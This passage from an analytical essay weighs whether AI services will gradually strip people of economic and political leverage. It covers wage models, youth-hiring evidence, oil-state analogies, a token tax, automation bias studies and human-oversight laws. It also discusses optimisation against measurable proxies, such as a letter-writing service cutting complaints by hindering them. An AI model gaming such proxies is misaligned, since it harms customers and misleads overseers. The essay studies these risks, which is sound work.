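The effect can be large. With s at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, the economy uses 90 units of machine work for every unit of human work, because there are nine times as many automated tasks as human ones and buyers use ten times as much of each. If services suddenly become able to do 99% of tasks but nobody has built more data centres, machine capacity is scarce, while people crowd into the few tasks only they can do, until a person costs no more than a machine. Labour's share falls to about 1%, instead of the 9% in the table. At 90% automation, wages could buy nearly 28 times as much as before automation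 began, but they now fall back to their level before automation.

That example is deliberately extreme, because companies would build more data centres. With eleven times as much machine capacity, c would stay at 0.01, labour's share would be 9%, and wages would buy three times as much as they did at 90%. So whether workers get richer or poorer late in the process depends on how fast companies build machines relative to how fast they automate tasks. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising if there are always enough complex tasks that have not yet been automated.

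The formula also assumes that the list of tasks never changes, but David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs under titles that did not exist in 1940. New tasks restore people's leverage only if people do them better than AI services, and a service that can already do most things might take on a new task from the first day. New work can also come late. *Position*, the 2026 proposal for a tax on AI, cites "Engels' pause" in Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. Displaced hand-weavers and their children eventually found other work, but the weavers had too little bargaining power to share in the gains at the time.

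Finally, a group's income may not reflect its control. The dockworkers' share of national income is tiny, yet they could stop much of the country's trade. A labour share of 53% also doesn't show how wages are divided among workers. If the last 10% of tasks took ten years of training, a small profession might collect most of the wages while everybody else competed for casual work. The formula treats all workers as one person, so it cannot distinguish this from a broad middle class.

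### Who has lost work so far

If services had already taken over enough work to reduce people's leverage, employers should need noticeably fewer workers. So far, the evidence suggests only that some employers are hiring fewer young people.

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same group of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could plausibly do or speed up, then compares employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

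Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

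The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models to separate occupations where people mostly delegated tasks to AI from those where they mostly used it to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where delegation was common but not in the others.

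There are good reasons not to attribute all of this to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and that sample has a higher share of large firms and exposed jobs than the country as a whole. The biggest doubt concerns education. In a simple comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference is only about 9 points among occupations with similar proportions of graduates. That could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, or that AI has hurt them because it is good at what universities teach.

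*You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found a similar pattern in government records that match workers to employers. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring began to fall immediately, but very few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months, so either they were cutting back in anticipation or something else was reducing hiring. Interest rates had risen sharply in 2022, for example, and technology companies were already shedding staff, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap when they exclude technology firms and allow for exposure to interest rates.

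French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that reported intensive AI use did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and links it to remote work, arguing that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. In the American data, however, adjusting for remote work hardly changes the gap.

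The evidence that AI has reduced employment is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Mehdi and Frenette, in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring, but they find that the problem is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places such as shops and restaurants, where a chatbot can't do much of the job. However, the Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations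 since 2019, mostly because people who lost such jobs had more trouble finding new ones. Part of that rise may predate generative AI.

Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms' employment and sales grew after they adopted AI, although employment fell where firms used it for administrative processes. This fits well with the objection that cheaper automated work lets firms expand and hire more people. It doesn't show that total employment grew, because firms that adopt AI may take customers from firms that don't, and those firms may then cut jobs.

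Genre and Parpais report that firms in a Banque de France survey expected generative AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The survey covered some 7,000 firms in early 2026, and two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly for support functions. But the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, and adds that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

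Whether employers stop hiring or dismiss workers matters for leverage. Workers who already have jobs fill the gaps left by AI services. They seem to have kept their position, and experienced ones may even have gained where AI helps them. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job can't threaten to strike or negotiate with an employer. If this continues, workers would lose leverage slowly as one generation retires and a smaller one replaces it, and fewer people would have the experience to fill the gaps.

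Labour's share of national income is a broader but less precise measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite a US share of about 60% that has been remarkably stable for more than a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts only businesses outside farming, put the share at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. But most of that fall happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before generative AI. Economists have blamed offshoring, the growing power of large companies, earlier kinds of automation and changes in how statisticians count software and self-employment. The century of stability is somewhat reassuring because it covers the automation of most farm and factory work, but less so given the table above, in which labour's share holds up well until quite late.

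### States that don't need taxpayers

Losing wages would also reduce people's influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers granted rights largely because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. A state that needs willing soldiers, for example, has to give them a reason to fight. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that similar needs helped turn the autocracies of South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations.

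Rentier states are the best available test of what happens when a state does not depend on its citizens for taxes. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani popularized the term in the 1980s for states that live mainly on income from abroad, usually from oil. Such a state can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to give them a say in government. Much the same might happen in a state that came to live on the profits of AI.

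The evidence for this effect is reasonable but disputed. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even allowing for income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that this compares countries that differ in many other ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears only from about 1980. Before the nationalisations of the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the oil money, so governments had less to spend on staying in power.

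If Andersen and Ross are right, people's leverage depends mainly on whether the state itself collects the income from oil or AI. Having oil in the ground or AI in the economy would not be enough to reduce it.

Established democracies also seem to cope much better with oil wealth. Norway was a stable democracy when oil companies found its first large field in 1969, and it still is. Countries that adopt AI widely while they have fair elections and independent courts may resemble Norway more than Saudi Arabia. But Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while depending on oil revenue, and then lost its democracy.

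*Position* overstates the parallel when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give their citizens free schooling and health care and employ a large proportion of them. Saudi citizens are mostly comfortable but have little say in how the country is run. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative rather than absolute disempowerment. It suggests that a state can look after its people without needing their taxes, at least while it has plenty of money.

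The Gulf states also show that workers can be essential and still have little leverage. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population and do nearly all the private-sector work. These economies would stop without them, yet they have no vote and very little influence, because employers can find replacements abroad and the government can deport anyone who causes trouble. Citizens have far more influence, though their work matters much less. So leverage depends on people's rights and how easily they can be replaced, as well as on whether their work is needed. This weakens the objection that gaps will protect workers. It also weakens premise 3, since citizens who do little of the work can still be treated well if they have the right legal status.

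The analogy with oil states may understate the danger of AI in one respect. Every oil state still needs people to staff its police, army and ministries, and those people can refuse orders. AI could replace some of them as well as the taxpayers.

### Taxing the use of AI

If automation removes wages, the obvious remedy is to tax the automation and pay people from the proceeds. *Position* borrows a formula from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income: (1−α)/(1+ε(1−α)). Here 1−α is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 (an illustrative value) and labour earns 60% of income, the ceiling is 46%. If labour's share falls to 9%, the ceiling falls to 8.6%. Rich countries now collect about a third of national income in taxes of all kinds, so they would then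 need another source of revenue.

The proposal is a tax on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write and that AI companies use for billing. A 10% tax would raise ten cents for each dollar a customer spends on tokens. The customer's country would collect the tax wherever the model runs, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Small providers would be exempt. Businesses that buy AI from other businesses would not pay the tax either, because it would apply only to final consumption.

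Collecting the tax is an unsolved technical problem. AI companies could underreport their tokens, so the cloud companies that run the models would check the count, first with external tests. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, as Norway has done with oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produces its output. *Position* concedes that the first two methods don't work yet, so for now only inspection would work, and companies would fight it to protect their trade secrets. A company that runs an open model on its own computers would avoid these checks unless governments tracked advanced chips.

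The tax also faces political obstacles. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which fell mainly on American companies, the United States threatened tariffs. *Position* suggests that a group of countries such as the European Union would be harder to intimidate. It also responds to the complaint that the tax would drive away innovation, saying that governments could phase it in only when AI profits become very large.

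*Position* argues for taxing tokens rather than computation because a more efficient model might write the same thousand tokens with half the computation, which would halve the revenue from a computation tax. But the token tax has the same problem because it is a percentage of the bill. If competition makes providers pass the saving on to customers, the bill halves, and so does the tax. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, though revenue would still fall if a better model needed fewer tokens to do the job.

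The exemption for businesses is a more serious weakness. *Position* reasonably defends it as a way to avoid discouraging investment, and other consumption taxes work in a similar way. But the insurer that replaced its claims adjusters with three linked programs would pay no token tax, because it buys AI to sell something else, and its customers would pay none on the insurance they buy. The tax would fall on people who chat with an AI model at home and miss most of the work that people used to be paid to do. To reach that work, governments would have to tax the final products, through something like value-added tax, or tax the insurer's profits.

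Even without the exemption, the tax would do little to keep people in work. If a service costs a hundredth of what a person costs, a 10% tax leaves it about 90 times cheaper. The rate would have to reach 9,900% to remove an employer's financial reason to prefer the service. The tax could still raise useful revenue. In the model with s at 0.5 and 99% of tasks automated, services earn 91% of income, so a 10% tax on all services would raise about 9% of national income. That could pay for a modest income for everyone but would not replace existing taxes.

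Kulveit and colleagues reply that such payments make people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. The evidence from oil states gives this some support, particularly if Andersen and Ross are right that the trouble starts when governments collect the money themselves, as they would by design under a token tax. Tilly's argument also implies that the state would listen most to whoever funds it. Under a token tax, that would be a few AI and cloud companies, and the cloud companies would also be in charge of checking the bills. If AI companies passed the tax on to their customers, people would formally remain taxpayers, but many would be paying with money the state had just given them, so they could hardly threaten the state by withholding it.

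People should still receive an income, but this problem means the remedy needs careful design. Norway puts its oil revenue into a national fund, spends roughly the fund's expected yearly return, and still taxes its citizens' income and spending heavily. Its government has therefore continued to need ordinary taxpayers. But Norway could collect these taxes because most Norwegians kept earning wages, and a country where labour received 9% of income would have much less to tax.

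## Whether competition forces people to hand over decisions or only tasks

People who do little of the work can still have a lot of influence if they make the important decisions. Company directors, for example, do almost none of their company's work but choose what it does. If AI services take over most tasks, people's influence will depend largely on whether leaders can keep making decisions without falling behind rivals who let software decide. Drexler thinks they can, at least for the largest decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt it.

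### Drexler's argument for keeping the largest decisions

In section 27 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler begins by conceding that competition will push people to let software decide when it makes better decisions than they do, counting both speed and quality. This applies most clearly to tactical decisions, the fast choices within a set plan. A missile defence system that waited for an officer to approve each launch would often fire too late, and a high-speed trading firm that waited for a person would lose money to firms that didn't.

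Quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, the slower choices about aims and plans. Leaders can revise a strategy over years and still respond quickly to events, because the strategy can include plans for fast action. Drexler gives the example of US nuclear strategy, which officials have developed over decades and which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike.

Drexler argues that leaders can keep making the strategic decisions with little loss of quality, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from. In an emergency that left no time to think, a leader could still make "a quick, gut choice" among the options. Leaders could also approve a strategy in advance that gives the software great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. Drexler expects that events requiring a completely new strategy at superhuman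 speed will be rare, particularly if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand.

Leaders also have a motive to keep their authority. Unless they are very confident that the software's choices will match what people want, handing over increasingly high-level decisions brings "increasing risks for declining (and ultimately slight) benefits". Drexler therefore expects leaders to stay in charge unless someone forces them out.

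The argument is good but has some gaps. A leader who approves a strategy with great flexibility for emergencies has already handed over the decisions that would matter most in an emergency. The motive for keeping authority also weakens as the software improves and earns people's confidence. Drexler acknowledges that leaders might lose their positions because more powerful people stop trusting them. For a chief executive, those people are the board and the shareholders, who can compare the company's profits with those of a rival that lets software decide. The argument also covers only senior people, not loan officers or regional managers, whose decisions are mostly tactical.

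### What human oversight costs a company

Kulveit and colleagues think companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps a fatal one. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resource allocation. They also give reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. A company can copy software for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for software.

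Drexler could accept much of this. A supermarket chain that reorders thousands of products every night can't have a person approve each order, and he doesn't suggest that it should. The two texts disagree about decisions such as whether to build a factory. A company makes few of these, and the directors' time costs almost nothing compared with the money at stake. Oversight would therefore put the company at a serious disadvantage only if it made the decisions worse.

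It could do that. Suppose a service gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share r of those mistakes, but also spoils a share w of the decisions that were right. Review then changes the share of right decisions by:

e·r − (1−e)·w

If the reviewer corrects half of the mistakes and spoils 2% of the good decisions, review raises the share of correct decisions by 3.2 percentage points when the service is wrong 10% of the time, but lowers it by about 1.5 points when the service is wrong 1% of the time. Review breaks even at an error rate of just under 4%. Below that rate, higher stakes don't make review worthwhile unless the errors the reviewer catches are the worst ones, because her own mistakes become more harmful too.

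Something like this may already happen in medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The doctors apparently made little use of its advice. A later trial found a modest improvement, and other work suggests that doctors gain more when they are also trained to use AI. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a hospital loses more when its doctors ignore a better model.

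Drexler's menu partly avoids the problem. If all the options are excellent, a leader can't do much damage whichever one she picks. For the same reason, her choice can't matter much by the measure the service used to draw up the menu, though it does matter for the things that measure leaves out.

Drexler also points out that the criteria for strategic decisions may be ambiguous, which gives leaders some protection from competition. If nobody agrees on what a country's schools are for, no rival can easily show that a minister chose badly. Companies have less of this protection because investors judge them by profit, and less profitable companies can go bankrupt or become easy takeover targets. Competition is therefore likely to put more pressure on companies than on governments to hand over decisions. Business writers have begun to add to this pressure. In *No One Works Here*, which MIT Sloan's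 *Future of Work* page summarises, Paul Cheek argues that companies fall behind when they keep people involved in decisions that AI can make more efficiently.

War is the main exception for governments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets, needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes the information that used to take hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. People still chose to go to war, as Drexler would predict, and commanders still made the targeting decisions, but presumably with much less time for each one.

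### A shortlist of four plans

Much of Drexler's argument depends on the idea that choosing from a menu keeps people in control. A hospital group, for example, might have to settle ten yes-or-no questions for its next ten-year plan, such as whether to keep the maternity ward at its smallest hospital. The answers can be combined into 1,024 plans. A planning service compares them all and gives the director a shortlist of four, and she picks one.

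One way to measure how much of the choice the service and the director each made is to count bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The service cut 1,024 plans to 4, which takes 8 bits, and the director cut 4 to 1, which takes 2. The service therefore appears to have made most of the decision.

Letting a service draw up the shortlist need not mean losing control. Suppose the director asked for the cheapest plans that meet medical standards, and all four plans on the shortlist close the small maternity ward. If she had asked instead for plans in which no woman has to travel more than 40 minutes to give birth, all four would have kept the ward open. In that case the service sorted the plans, but her aims determined how, so she still has plenty of influence.

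Now suppose the company that sells the service built it to rank plans by cost, and nothing the director types about travel times affects the ranking. She gets the same four plans whatever she wants. They may all be good plans, but her influence is at most 2 bits because she can choose only among those four. She cannot choose any of the other 1,020, which include every plan that keeps the ward.

Most real services would fall somewhere in between. If the service responds to eight descriptions of the director's aims with eight shortlists that don't overlap, she can reach 32 plans, which is 5 bits. With 256 such shortlists, she could reach all 1,024 plans, which is the full 10 bits. So the number of plans the service discards is a poor measure of her control. A better measure is the number of plans she could have ended up choosing if she had wanted something else.

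A hospital can also check this. The director can run the service again with different aims and see whether the shortlist changes, which takes little effort and offends nobody. She could hardly ask a human planning department to redo a year's work for a hypothetical set of values. But the check finds only the gaps she thinks to look for. If it never occurs to her that travel times matter, she won't discover that the service ignores them.

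Drexler suggests that services should draw up options by "Pareto criteria", dropping a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The service then doesn't have to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth, but the resulting list is rarely short. If the plans vary at random on three unrelated criteria, such as cost, travel time and staffing, about 29 of the 1,024 will remain on average. With five criteria, about 160 will. To cut the list to four, someone has to decide how much each criterion counts, and if the director doesn't, the people who configured the service will already have done so.

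Her own 2 bits also depend on whether she really chooses. If she takes the first plan on the list nine times out of ten and splits the rest of her picks evenly among the other three, her choices carry only about 0.6 bits. That is fine if the service ranks plans by her aims and she has good reason to trust it, but worrying if she would have taken the first plan whatever it was.

### How people treat a machine's recommendations

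Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. In a recent test, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Two-thirds of the participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random and with equal confidence.

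Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles, while those who had it solved 71% when it was right and only 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with the assistant were also nearly 12 percentage points more confident in their answers. The fall from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 80% figure, which covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask for help, presumably often because they were unsure.

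PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes a later experiment with 450 people in which incentives helped. Half of the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others, but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

A leader who uses a menu of options also needs to be able to reject the whole menu. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. Almost nobody with access to AI advice declined, although the advice was usually wrong. Without money at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would have reached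 by themselves. Paying for accuracy made people seek less advice and answer more accurately, but they remained much less willing to say they didn't know.

Puzzles and quizzes are very different from running a company, and the evidence is mixed on whether professionals judge AI suggestions better in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

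Other medical studies have found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical software makes a wrong judgement 26% more likely. If doctors would otherwise be wrong in 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise their error rate to about 25%.

The results may differ partly because of who took part and why. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. They did tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The mammogram experiment is a strong counterexample because it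 tested specialists on a task very close to their daily work.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with patients in real clinics, provides some more reassuring evidence. Doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, so they were evidently not copying what the chatbot wrote. But this part of the trial didn't test what they would do if the chatbot made a serious mistake.

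Training might also make people more selective about which advice they follow. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide within seconds whether the aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the algorithm gave wrong advice on the easier images, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for 702 young civilians with some university education from nine countries, after adjusting for differences in background. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made no real difference to the civilians.

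This is what good oversight should look like, with people giving more weight to advice that has proved reliable. But West Point's training may not be responsible, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people mistrust algorithms more often than they trust them too much. The 45% figure is doubtful because the number of trials in the comparison is about the same as the number of easier rounds in which people received any advice from the algorithm. It therefore probably includes many cases in which people kept a correct answer that the algorithm agreed with.

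The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when the correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. A leader can pick a different plan from a list with no effort, but working out that all four plans are missing something takes a lot. Some studies in *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure makes people rely more on automation, while others found the opposite. It is therefore unclear whether leaders making the quick, gut choice Drexler describes would exercise much judgment of their own.

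The tasks in all these experiments had right answers, which most strategic decisions don't have. The experiments also included far more wrong advice than a good service would give, so they probably overestimate how vigilant people would be. Kahn and colleagues note that an earlier review found people make more such errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Someone who has seen a service get 500 decisions right will find it hard to read the next one carefully.

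### From doing the work to supervising it

Companies have so far mostly handed tasks to AI and asked employees to check the results. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) gives the best account, drawing on a study of more than 20 companies by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Between 2023 and 2025, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees in health care, retail, manufacturing and finance (including insurance and real estate). Where companies used generative AI, professional and technical workers increasingly supervised a process instead of carrying it out themselves.

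One company, which the study calls Epsilon, insures valuable assets. Its field agents used to search through long manuals and standards to judge how risky a property was. Epsilon wants an AI tool to find and summarise the relevant material, so that the agents only review it for accuracy and relevance. At an investment firm, a tool was meant to draft proposals to new clients by predicting what the firm's experts would say, and staff would then correct them. Some customer service workers who used to talk to customers now watch a bot do it.

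Formally, this is close to what Drexler predicted, since the software suggests and people decide. But the agent who once read the manuals now sees only what the tool has selected from them, much like the hospital director with her four plans. He can spot a mistake in the summary if he knows the manuals well, but he can't easily tell when the tool has left out a relevant rule. New agents may never learn the manuals.

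Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools were meant to let people work with less expertise, while others required as much as before or more. They expect supervisory jobs to vary just as widely in quality. Nuclear power station operators have interesting, well-paid work, but factory workers who oversee automated machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Some of the new AI jobs may consist of tediously checking machine-written text.

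The study also gives some evidence against the idea that competition dictates how companies use AI. Armstrong and Shah found so much variation between companies that they think employers have considerable freedom to decide. If strict oversight were already ruinous, companies in the same industry would probably have dropped it. But it is early to draw that conclusion, because these were mostly large companies running early experiments, and the interviews ended before the more capable agents of 2026 came out. While its rivals are still running pilots, a company can keep extensive oversight without falling behind.

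Employers can at least get staff to check more carefully. Murray, in *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, reports that the researchers advise holding people accountable for what AI produces in their name, because convincing work can hide mistakes that nobody traces. They point to airports, where random extra screenings keep security staff attentive. The insurer could similarly slip a few deliberately wrong proposals into each adjuster's files and count how many the adjuster corrects. The insurer would also learn the value of r in the formula above, which few companies seem to know.

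Supervision becomes harder when the system takes many actions in a row. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people pay less attention when repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's actions. They add that long reliance on automation may erode the skills that supervisors need.

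### Laws that require human oversight

If competition does punish companies for keeping people in charge, a law could require all companies to keep them there. No company would then gain an advantage by dropping oversight, at least over competitors in the same country. Lawmakers like this approach, and Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government.

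The most ambitious example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as software for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that recognise people from a distance, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

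Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some of them, to 2 August 2028. Nobody has to comply with them yet, so there is no evidence on how well Article 14 works.

The experience with older rules isn't encouraging. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. For example, the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State calls for "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition.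 Green argues that most research shows people can't provide this oversight reliably. They defer to bad advice from algorithms, and when they do override it, they often do so in the wrong cases.

He thinks such rules can be worse than useless. An agency that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it if a person has to sign off on each decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the employee who signed.

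The newer experiments suggest that Green's conclusion is slightly too strong. Cadets did fairly well, small payments doubled the rate at which people rejected bad advice, and experts on realistic tasks often show little bias. A law can require overseers to have the knowledge, the time and a reason to care, but an inspector can check whether someone signed a form much more easily than whether she thought about it.

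If every insurer must have a person approve each claim, insurers will still compete to make approval cheap. An adjuster who handles two hundred files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and one who handles four hundred costs half as much per file. Both comply with the rule, so a mandate can keep people in the process while companies cut the time those people need to be useful. Kulveit and colleagues discuss oversight requirements as one possible remedy, but also warn that they may work poorly unless many countries adopt them.

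Green would move the human judgement to an earlier stage. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight improves the results. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the explanation and a democratic process had approved it. This fits well with Drexler's distinction, because decisions about whether to use a system and what it should aim at are slow and come up rarely, so people have time to make them properly. The evidence could include the test from the shortlist example, in which the agency changes the stated aims and checks whether the recommendations change too.

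The software would need new approval whenever it changed substantially, which for current AI models can mean every few months. Green's proposal also covers only governments. A private insurer could follow the same process voluntarily, but it would pay for it while its rivals did not.

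## How bounded services can combine into outcomes nobody chose

A hospital director can set the aims of her own AI planning service and test whether it follows them, but she can't do the same for the services that other hospitals, drug suppliers and insurers use, or control how all these services affect one another. Every service might do exactly what its client asked and still help produce a health system that none of the clients would have chosen.

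Bounded services could combine into outcomes nobody chose because they optimise measures that only partly match what people want, because competition keeps whatever spreads, or because automated firms come to trade mainly with each other. The arguments for all three rest largely on scenarios about the future. The best evidence comes from the software that companies already use to set prices.

### Getting what can be measured

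In the half of *What failure looks like* about gradual decline, Christiano compares two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase people's wealth on paper than their control over resources. Institutions already favour the goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to give those goals a larger advantage, because it can search through far more ways of reaching them.

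Suppose the insurer from earlier sections judges its letters to customers by how few complaints they produce, and a writing service tries thousands of versions. Some versions reduce complaints because they explain the decision better, and others because customers can no longer work out how to complain. The insurer can't tell these apart from the complaint count, and the service has no goal beyond writing the next letter.

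A letter's score M is then the sum of V, the improvement from better explanations, and G, the improvement from discouraging people. Suppose each unit of G does c units of harm to customers, so the net benefit is V − cG. If V and G vary independently around zero, following bell curves with variances v and g, the expected net benefit of a letter with score M is:

M × (v − c·g) / (v + g)

With both variances equal to 1, the best of 10 letters scores about 2.2 on average and the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6. The larger search raises the expected benefit to customers from about 0.5 to 1.1 if c is 0.5, but raises the expected harm from about 1.1 to 2.3 if c is 2. A more powerful search therefore helps or harms people depending on whether the honest ways of raising the score do more good than the dishonest ways do harm. This agrees with the qualification in premise 4 that harm is expected only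 where institutions already reward the wrong things.

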